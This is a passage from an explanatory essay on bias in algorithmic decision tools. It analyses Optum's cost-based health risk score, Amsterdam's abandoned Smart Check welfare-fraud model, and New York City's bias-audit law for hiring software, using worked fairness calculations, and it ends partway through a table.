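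Suppose, for illustration, that the health system spends $5,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $4,000 on Black patients. A patient correctly forecast to cost $20,000 could then be a white patient with four conditions or a Black patient with five. A Black patient with four conditions would cost $16,000 and rank below an equally ill white patient. More accurate cost forecasts would not fix this, because the forecasts in this example are already perfect.

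The researchers knew that no score can satisfy every fairness measure (one of them, Sendhil Mullainathan, had helped prove it), so they chose calibration as the most relevant one. The score was roughly calibrated for cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But the score was not calibrated for health, as measured by chronic conditions. People disagreed about which fairness measure to apply to COMPAS, whereas here the same measure gave opposite results for two outcomes.

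Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that developers should check for "a parity of predictions" before a product reaches patients. Optum's algorithm would have passed such a check if the auditor had tested its predictions of cost. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to start earlier, by asking who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why the proxy represents the goal.

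### Construct validity

Social scientists use construct validity to judge whether a proxy is good enough. A construct is an abstract idea, such as need, intelligence or social class, that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from things they can. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) divide construct validity into seven aspects and use the hospital algorithm as one of their examples. They do not apply convergent or hypothesis validity to it, so the table's rows for those two aspects extend their analysis.

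| Aspect | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| **Face validity** | Do the results look plausible? | Mostly, since very ill people tend to have expensive care |
| **Content validity** | Does the measure cover the whole idea and nothing else? | No, because cost also reflects access to care |
| **Convergent validity** | Does it agree with established measures of the same idea? | Partly, since cost rises with illness but by less for Black patients |
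| **Discriminant validity** | Does it pick up some other idea by accident? | Yes, it picks up racial differences in access |
| **Predictive validity** | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | Unevenly, since equal predicted costs go with worse health in Black patients |
| **Hypothesis validity** | Does it support what researchers already believe about the idea? | Poorly, since it understates a well-known gap in health |
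| **Consequential validity** | What happens when people use it? | Sicker Black patients lose places to healthier white ones |

Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree and has to be argued for, so a seven-item checklist can't settle it. Their own argument about discriminant validity shows why. They treat it as suspicious that only 18% of the patients identified for the programme were Black. But Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so the algorithm selected them at a higher rate than white patients. The 18% figure looks low only when patients' health is taken into account. Black patients in the sample had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more.

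Comparing one score with another can also give false reassurance. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Scores that all rely on cost will tend to agree, so their agreement is little evidence that they measure need. UnitedHealth also defended its model by pointing to cost. The company accurately described the model as "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", but hospitals were using it to find people who needed care.

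### Changing the target variable

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target variable. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. None used race. The researchers trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's predictions.

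| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total cost** | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| **Avoidable cost** | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| **Active chronic conditions** | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group accounted for less of the total spending but almost as much of the avoidable spending, which a care programme might reduce. A hospital that compared the models only on avoidable spending could easily have thought that the choice between the two targets hardly mattered.

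A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy for health need. It gives mild and severe illnesses the same weight, and a condition usually enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients, so the count may miss more of their illnesses. If so, the true gap in health was wider than the researchers measured, and a model trained on the count would still underestimate Black patients' needs to some extent.

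Optum objected that its score was only one input and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. It called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" in a statement to *Nature* that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The study allows a rough test of how much doctors corrected the score's bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had filled the same number of places at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, so doctors corrected very little of the bias. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

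A developer who can only train a model to predict cost may be able to improve the risk score by removing some of the model's inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital data released by the original researchers. One model had 150 inputs, including past spending, age, sex and race. The other had only the 128 inputs that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year.

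This happens because past spending partly reflects access to care. If two people are equally ill today, the one with higher past bills may find it easier to see a doctor, and will probably have higher bills next year too. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this for models that are linear in the extra input. Removing that input reduces the average squared error in predicting the true outcome if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it rises with the proxy but falls as the true outcome rises. A developer usually cannot check how the input relates to the true outcome without data on that outcome. The hospital comparison is also not an exact test of Optum's product, because the larger model used race and Optum's did not.

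A small amount of health data may be enough to reveal a bad target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that a method called AEquity, tested on the same three targets, could identify the least biased one from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. To use the method this way, someone still has to think of the better target and record it.

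### Need, benefit or equal chances

Even a perfect measure of need would not settle who should get a place in the care program. Suppose a man with six chronic conditions is in the last weeks of a terminal illness, while a woman with two keeps returning to the emergency department because nobody has adjusted her insulin. He is sicker, but weekly calls from a nurse might help her far more. The hospital would have to choose between giving priority to the worst off, which favors him, and improving health as much as possible, which favors her.

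This choice also affects the racial composition of the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management works mainly by preventing the sudden crises that put people in hospital. Avoidable cost might therefore be a better proxy for benefit than the number of chronic conditions. Selecting patients by avoidable cost produced a group that was 21.0% Black, compared with 26.7% when selecting by chronic conditions. Avoidable cost is still only a proxy, since a patient can be likely to have a crisis that no nurse could prevent. A hospital could measure benefit properly by offering some places at random and comparing the results, but it would also have to decide what counts as a benefit. If it counts money saved, patients on whom the system already spends too little will again look like poor candidates.

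A lottery among all the patients in the study would have given Black patients about 12% of the places, fewer than the biased algorithm did, although they were sicker on average. It would have given everyone an equal chance and required no predictions. A lottery among people with equal cost scores would have produced the 18.3% above. A lottery among patients with similar needs looks much fairer, but the hospital would have to measure need to run it.

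### The response since 2019

When the researchers contacted the developer, Optum, it repeated their analysis on almost 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and Optum then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was an experiment, and Optum did not say at the time whether it would change the product.

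Milliman, an actuarial firm, tested its own MARA risk scores for racial bias in 2020 using similar measures. Its models already left out prior cost, to avoid inflating the scores of people who had received too much care. But *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a 2026 review, says that researchers still often use spending or the number of visits as a proxy for health. The review is describing research practice there, and does not count how many of the products used by hospitals do the same.

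New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth in October 2019, as the Star Tribune reported. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

A 2024 rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. Optum's algorithm used age and sex, so this duty might have led a hospital to examine it. But race was not an input, and the bias came from predicting cost instead of need. The National Health Law Program also points out, in *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*, that many health-care tools fall outside the rule's definition.

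In July 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended disparate-impact liability under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal funding. It will still consider statistical disparities, but only as part of the evidence of intentional discrimination. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the bias they found as inadvertent, so a similar algorithm would now be hard to challenge under Title VI. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, explains that the change does not extend to other laws. HHS said in June 2026 that the core protections of the section 1557 rule remained in effect, although a federal court had struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions.

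## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried to find and remove bias in a welfare-fraud model before adopting it, whereas researchers and journalists found the racial disparities in COMPAS and the US hospital algorithm only after both were in wide use. The city began developing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed a closer look. City staff measured its errors for different groups, asked welfare recipients for advice and corrected the worst disparity they found. The city abandoned the model in November 2023, after a pilot on real applications.

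### The childcare benefits scandal

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes an earlier scandal that Dutch officials wanted to avoid repeating. In 2019 the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years, officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. Amnesty International (2023) calls the algorithm discriminatory and says that it contributed to the scandal, though it was not the only cause.

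Until 2007, Amsterdam sent someone to the home of every person who applied for welfare. It also used a system called the Fraud Scorecard, which treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy, said the city built Smart Check to check only the people who needed checking. By his figures, more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no evidence of wrongdoing.

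Being investigated is a burden even for applicants who are cleared. Officials can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and in some cases visit their homes unannounced. Meanwhile, an applicant with no other income may be waiting for the first payment.

### How Smart Check worked

Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to the investigations department. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this first screening and flag fewer people, with greater accuracy and without bias against vulnerable groups. According to one internal projection, the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million each year.

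The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 features, such as assets, earlier benefit applications and number of registered addresses. None of the features recorded gender or nationality, and the developers tried to leave out proxies such as postcode. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' technical account of the investigation.

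A flag did not lead to automatic rejection. One employee checked whether the case was worth investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations by city staff to predict whether a case was "investigation-worthy", a label that covers paperwork errors as well as fraud. Sennay Ghebreab, director of a civic AI lab at the University of Amsterdam that the city consulted, warned that past investigations carry past biases. If caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with one ethnic group, the model could learn to rate that group as riskier.

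### The Participation Council's rejection

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on work and welfare. City staff first presented the plan to the Council in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, the Council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project.

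The City of Amsterdam records three objections from the Council. The Council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud. It thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate, since by its estimate only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

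The developers removed age and some other variables and continued development. This addressed part of the first objection but did not address the third. The Council had given non-binding advice on whether the city should build the model at all, and the city used that advice to improve the model. The city's account says that citizen participation played "a crucial role" in development, and the City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* offers Smart Check as an example for other projects. The guidelines acknowledge that some decisions will go against what citizens advise, and they tell staff to make clear from the start what influence participants will have.

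Elected politicians had little more say. City council members heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was supposed to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party, said they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have agreed, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. He may be right, but that view also makes consultation pointless. If the city took a refusal as a sign of emotion, nothing the Council said could have counted as a reason to stop.

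### Four measures of the same model

The city defined a fair model as one with equal false positive shares, meaning that it wrongly flags the same proportion of all people in each group. A wrongful investigation hurts the person investigated, so the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. It considered requiring equal false discovery rates instead, but rejected them because it saw them as a measure of the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups.

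*The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), a guide for the city's developers, gives a similar argument for systems in general. It separates assistive systems, which harm people by overlooking them, from punitive ones, which harm people by selecting them. For punitive systems it recommends comparing false positives. It also favors the false positive share for a practical reason: a city can calculate it from the number of wrong flags and the size of the group, whereas the false positive rate requires knowing how many people had nothing wrong with their applications, including those the city never investigated.

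Lighthouse Reports published the original model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The base rates in the last row follow from the other figures.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection rate (flagged)** | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| **False positive share** | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| **False positive rate** | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| **False discovery rate** | 39.60% | 33.33% |
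| **Base rate (investigation-worthy)** | about 47% | about 60% |

The base rates can be calculated from the model's wrongful flags. For every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model wrongly flagged 137, or 25.86% of those whose applications needed no investigation. About 530 applicants therefore needed no investigation (137 divided by 0.2586), and the other 470 were investigation-worthy. For every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model wrongly flagged 177, or 43.88% of those who needed no investigation, so about 403 needed none and 597 were investigation-worthy.

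On the first three measures, non-Dutch applicants fared worse. The model was 53% more likely to flag them and 29% more likely to flag them wrongly. Among people whose applications were in order, it was 70% more likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate, since 40% of flags on them were wrong, compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants. This is because the model also made many more correct flags among non-Dutch applicants, 354 per 1,000 against 209, so wrong flags were a smaller share of their total.

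Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about COMPAS in the same way. Someone who wants a flag to mean the same thing for everyone could conclude from the Amsterdam figures that the model was biased against Dutch people.

These figures also show a weakness in the city's chosen measure. If both groups had a false positive share of 13.70%, the city would have met its own requirement. But an applicant with nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged if non-Dutch and a 26% chance if Dutch, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing wrong. When base rates differ, equalising the false positive share leaves blameless people in the group with the higher base rate more likely to be wrongly investigated.

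Those base rates are close to the share of cases that staff had labelled investigation-worthy in the training data, which was more than half. In ordinary work, caseworkers flag about 7% of people on benefits, so the base rates should not be taken as the share of Amsterdam's applicants who make mistakes. The base rates also depend on caseworkers' judgement, so part of the difference between the groups could reflect how strictly staff treated each group.

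### Reweighting the training data

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The analysts also tested the city's caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the model's disparities were larger.

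The developers tried to correct the difference between Western and non-Western nationalities by reweighting the training data, which changes how much each past case counts when the model learns. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had been investigation-worthy and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the other two combinations.

As an invented example, suppose the data contain 500 past cases from each group, and staff had labelled 40% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western ones as worth investigating. Half of all the cases have that label, so each combination of nationality and label would contain 250 cases if the two were unrelated. The standard formula weights each case by 250 divided by the actual number of cases in its combination.

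| | Actual cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Western, investigation-worthy** | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| **Western, not investigation-worthy** | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| **Non-Western, investigation-worthy** | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| **Non-Western, not investigation-worthy** | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

The developers then retrain the model on the weighted data, in which nationality no longer predicts the label. The model is therefore less likely to raise an applicant's score for a feature merely because it is more common among non-Western applicants. The developers use nationality only to calculate the weights, so the finished model doesn't need it as an input.

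In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. It also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had not tried to correct other disparities, and the one between men and women remained. The first model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they fared even worse under the reweighted one. The city had not looked at parenthood in its bias analysis. Lighthouse Reports found this disparity later by sending code for the city to run on its records.

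The gap in false discovery rates grew too. The impossibility theorems allow several gaps to shrink together, so Lighthouse Reports is wrong to call this kind of result "mathematically guaranteed" and to argue that when base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates will always widen the gap in false discovery rates, selection rates or both.

The city's figures show that some gaps can be narrowed without widening others. Suppose staff cancel a quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random. The selection rate for this group falls from 53% to 40% and the false positive rate from 44% to 33%, which brings both closer to the Dutch figures. The false discovery rate stays at 33%, because a random choice removes right and wrong flags in equal proportion. This would be a bad rule because it lets more errors through and treats people differently by nationality, but it widens no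 gap that Lighthouse Reports mentions. No theorem required parents to lose out, and Amsterdam's false discovery gap widened because of how reweighting changed this particular model.

### The 2023 pilot

The city then used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications, where a flag could lead to an investigation. According to the journalists, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, instead of fewer, and was no better at identifying the applications that deserved scrutiny. Its bias had also changed direction.

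| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Gender wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| **Caseworkers** | Dutch | Women |
| **First model, in tests** | Non-Dutch | Men |
| **Reweighted model, in tests** | About equal | Men |
| **Reweighted model, in the pilot** | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man.

The sources disagree about the dates. The city's project page says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, while the Algorithm Register says April to July and Lighthouse Reports says June to August. The alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, announced the end of the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the project in autumn 2024, which is probably a mistake, since the organisation's technical account also gives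 November 2023.

A more important disagreement concerns the results. The project page says, without giving figures, that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, so its account is easier to check, although it had to rely on the city to run the tests. It also reports that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left no direct comparison between the two, but the Pulitzer Center article says that a person reviewed each application at the same time. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any claim that the model did better or worse than caseworkers depends on results from an earlier period.

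The two accounts of bias may be compatible, because a pilot of this size can show a difference between groups without establishing that the model caused it. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in about 15% of pilots. If both counts of wrong flags were doubled, the figure would be about 3%.

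De Koning and others wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and improve the model. Groot Wassink refused because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. No model can meet that technical requirement, because a test on a limited number of people always leaves some doubt. The city's caseworkers would not have met it either. Amsterdam's handbook advises developers to agree with stakeholders on how large a disparity to tolerate, but says there is no accepted way to choose the number.

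The entry for Smart Check in the public Algorithm Register is partly out of date. It was last changed in September 2025 and marks the model as out of use, but it still includes the claim that the model treats most groups more equally than caseworkers do and is better at finding applications to investigate.

### Why the model failed

The best-supported explanation for the extra flags is that the model learned from people whom staff had already chosen to investigate, but the city used it on everyone who applied. More than half of the people in the training data were investigation-worthy. Suppose a model catches half of the investigation-worthy cases and wrongly flags a quarter of the others. If 500 of 1,000 cases are investigation-worthy, roughly as in the training data, it makes 250 correct flags and 125 wrong ones. If only 70 of 1,000 applicants are investigation-worthy, it makes 35 correct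 flags and about 233 wrong ones. The share of flags that are wrong rises from a third to 87%, even though the model distinguishes the two kinds of case equally well in both groups.

A cutoff of 0.56 was therefore probably too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports reaches the same conclusion from the pilot data, in which wrong flags had become much more common relative to missed cases. The city could have corrected this by raising the cutoff, but the model would then have missed more of the cases that needed attention, so it might still not have been better than a caseworker.

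The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting, which was designed to make the model less inclined to flag non-Western applicants, may have overcorrected because the adjustment suited past cases that looked quite different from the people who applied in 2023. This fits the change in bias by nationality. It does not easily explain the change by gender, because the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often in tests but wrongly flagged women more often in the pilot. The model was the same both times, so the difference must come from the applicants, the way staff judged them, or chance.

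Subjective judgement could also have distorted the results, since the city admitted that staff could reasonably disagree about which cases were worth investigating. If staff were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, they would have recorded some wrong flags as correct, and the model would have looked less biased against that group than it was. This might help explain why both the caseworkers and the pilot seemed to treat Dutch nationals worse. No published test has examined this possibility, and the first model still appeared biased against non-Dutch applicants when investigators checked its flags.

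The city anticipated this problem in its handbook. It advises developers who cannot trust their labels to consider other approaches, such as counterfactual fairness, which Lazo chose for his imaginary bank. Amsterdam instead compared false positives, so it relied on its staff to decide which flags were false.

### Profiling and the return to caseworkers

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, advised the city on its AI systems and opposed Smart Check before the pilot began. He argued that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes. The pilot shows how hard it would be to check the model's treatment of such specific groups. Four yes-or-no characteristics produce 16 combinations, so 1,600 applicants would give an average of 100 people per group. If the model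 wrongly flagged a tenth of each group, the city would have about ten errors per group from which to draw a conclusion.

He also questioned whether a government may use records of past behaviour to judge what a citizen will do in the future, an objection that more data would not answer. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that risk profiling in general harms the right to a fair trial, the presumption of innocence and the right to equal treatment. According to guidance from Leiden University, processing personal data to decide which welfare applications get extra checks can easily count as profiling under EU data protection law. The law does not forbid all profiling, and the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit would allow it for welfare under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender.

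Others argue that the model should be judged against the alternative. After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to the caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than humans, and pointed out that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

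They have a point about the comparison. The city knows about its caseworkers' bias only because it needed a benchmark for the model, and it could adjust the model in ways it cannot adjust a person. But Anke van der Vliet, one of the Participation Council's longest-serving members, said the Council had always considered the old system discriminatory too. She objected to subjecting people on benefits to more suspicion of any kind, so showing that caseworkers are also biased does not answer her objection. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association feared that software would make mistakes even harder to challenge, because officials could hide behind it.

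The pilot's results on detection matter more than its results on bias. In a recommendation to the city in November 2023, de Zwart argued that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify the risk. If a model leads to more investigations without finding errors more reliably, there is little reason to use it, even if it is as fair as the staff it replaces. Berkers and Chen's stronger criticism is that the city then promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and postponed it several times.

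In *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias entirely, because everyone has it. A second employee already checks every decision on an application. He proposed adding random checks to the investigations that staff begin when something looks suspicious. Because random checks would include people nobody suspected, they would show how common errors are in each group, and therefore whom caseworkers overlook and whom they investigate too often. Smart Check's developers needed this information to train and test the model, but didn't have it.

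### What the money could have bought

Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The total is uncertain because existing teams did most of the work. If the projected savings of €2.4 million a year had been realistic, the city would have recovered this in less than three months, so the attempt was not unreasonable. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the city could have hired more people to talk to residents in person. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal instead with benefits that lag behind the cost of living, and with the requirement that recipients document every change in their lives that might affect their payments.

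De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Another entry in the Algorithm Register describes a similar system for smaller benefits, which allocates support to people on low incomes. People whose eligibility is unclear receive a letter inviting them to fill in a shortened application. Such a system can still be unfair, mainly by overlooking some groups more than others, but the people it wrongly selects get an unnecessary letter instead of being investigated.

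## New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools

New York City wrote a measure of fairness into law and made private employers report it, whereas Amsterdam's officials chose their own measure and decided whether Smart Check met it. Local Law 144, which New York passed in late 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies to software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, for example by ranking applications.

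### What the law requires

Employers and employment agencies may use a covered tool only if they arrange a bias audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the result must have audited the tool within the past year. The employer must then post a summary on its website. The department enforces the law and can fine an employer between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day.

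According to slides from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law covers jobs based in the city and fully remote jobs if the employer's only office is there. Candidates who live in the city must receive the notice. They can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it.

Most employers rent these tools from software companies, but the law puts no duty on those companies. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) explains that a city can regulate the employers within its borders but not a developer based elsewhere. An auditor may therefore have to persuade a software company to hand over data it isn't required to share.

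### How the definition narrowed

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Read broadly, that phrase could include any ranking a recruiter looks at. The department's rules limited it to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

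Suppose a firm bases its shortlist 40% on a tool's score, 40% on a recruiter's rating and 20% on a written test. The score does not outweigh the recruiter's rating, so the firm needs no audit. If the firm moves one percentage point from the rating to the score, it needs an audit, although the software and its effect on applicants have hardly changed.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts and read the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and the city did. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted blamed lobbying by software companies and large employers. The definition of a covered tool also leaves out scoring formulas whose weights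 a person sets by hand, even if that person chose the weights to discriminate.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate, 0.40, divided by the men's, 0.50, which is 0.8.

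American employers pay attention to 0.8 because of the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact (another name for disparate impact). The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8. If the tool had advanced 39 of them, their ratio would have been 0.78, which is below the threshold.

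The 0.8 threshold is a rule of thumb, so a ratio below it does not prove illegal discrimination and a higher one does not rule it out. A tool that advances 98% of men and 80% of women has a ratio of about 0.82, which is above the threshold, even though it rejects women ten times as often as men.

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can post the result and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The idea was that applicants would avoid biased employers, and that publicity and the risk of a discrimination case would push employers towards fairer tools. The law does prescribe a measure, whereas a draft European standard lets providers choose and justify their own.

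### What the ratio misses

The impact ratio does not account for qualifications. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 80 of the 100 women are qualified, and a tool advances 40 qualified people of each sex. The ratio is 1, but a qualified man has an 80% chance of advancing and a qualified woman only 50%. A sensible tool can also have a low ratio. If 50 of the men and 39 of the women hold a licence that the job legally requires, a tool that advances exactly those people has a ratio of 0.78. Comparing error rates, as researchers did with COMPAS, would be more informative, but employers rarely learn how well the people they rejected would have done the job.

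The audits do not cover age or disability, although US law forbids employers to discriminate on either ground. In 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, settled its first case about a biased hiring algorithm. The software automatically rejected older applicants, and an audit under Local Law 144 would not have measured this.

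Some tools give applicants a score instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor counts the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This treats someone just above the median the same as someone at the very top, as these invented scores show:

| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **90** | 50 | 0 |
| **60** | 0 | 50 |
| **40** | 50 | 50 |

Half of the men and half of the women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only people who score above 80, it will interview 50 men and no women. An earlier version of the city's rules used average scores, according to an auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues. The averages in this example are 65 for men and 50 for women, so the older measure would have shown a clear gap.

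### What the published audits show

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, most of which had recently hired graduates of Cornell University. The researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, including 11 employers that had published both.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by posting no audit. An employer without a report may use no covered tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have an audit that it never posted. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" when an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not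 to use them for jobs in New York.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but employers with bad results have a reason to hide them. *Null Compliance* mentions auditors who thought that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken its report down, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. A lawyer might well advise withholding bad results, because a single violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published low ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

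In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for a longer period and collected 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the nine low ratios out of 386 in the earlier study, because those reports contained about 30 ratios each and an audit needs only one low ratio to count toward the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, not sex alone.

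The formula divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had divided by the rate of a different group.

A larger problem is that many applicants do not state their race or sex. The auditor leaves them out of the calculation and reports how many there were. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for more applicants than the calculation included.

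Gerchick and colleagues examined how much this could matter by calculating the highest and lowest selection rate each group could have. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants have no recorded demographics. If all *x* applicants belong to the group, its true rate lies between *s*/(*n*+*x*) and (*s*+*x*)/(*n*+*x*). The table adds 20 applicants of unknown sex to the earlier example and, as the researchers did, leaves the other group's rate unchanged (50% for men).

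| Assumption about the 20 applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| **Left out of the calculation** | 40/100 = 40% | 0.80 |
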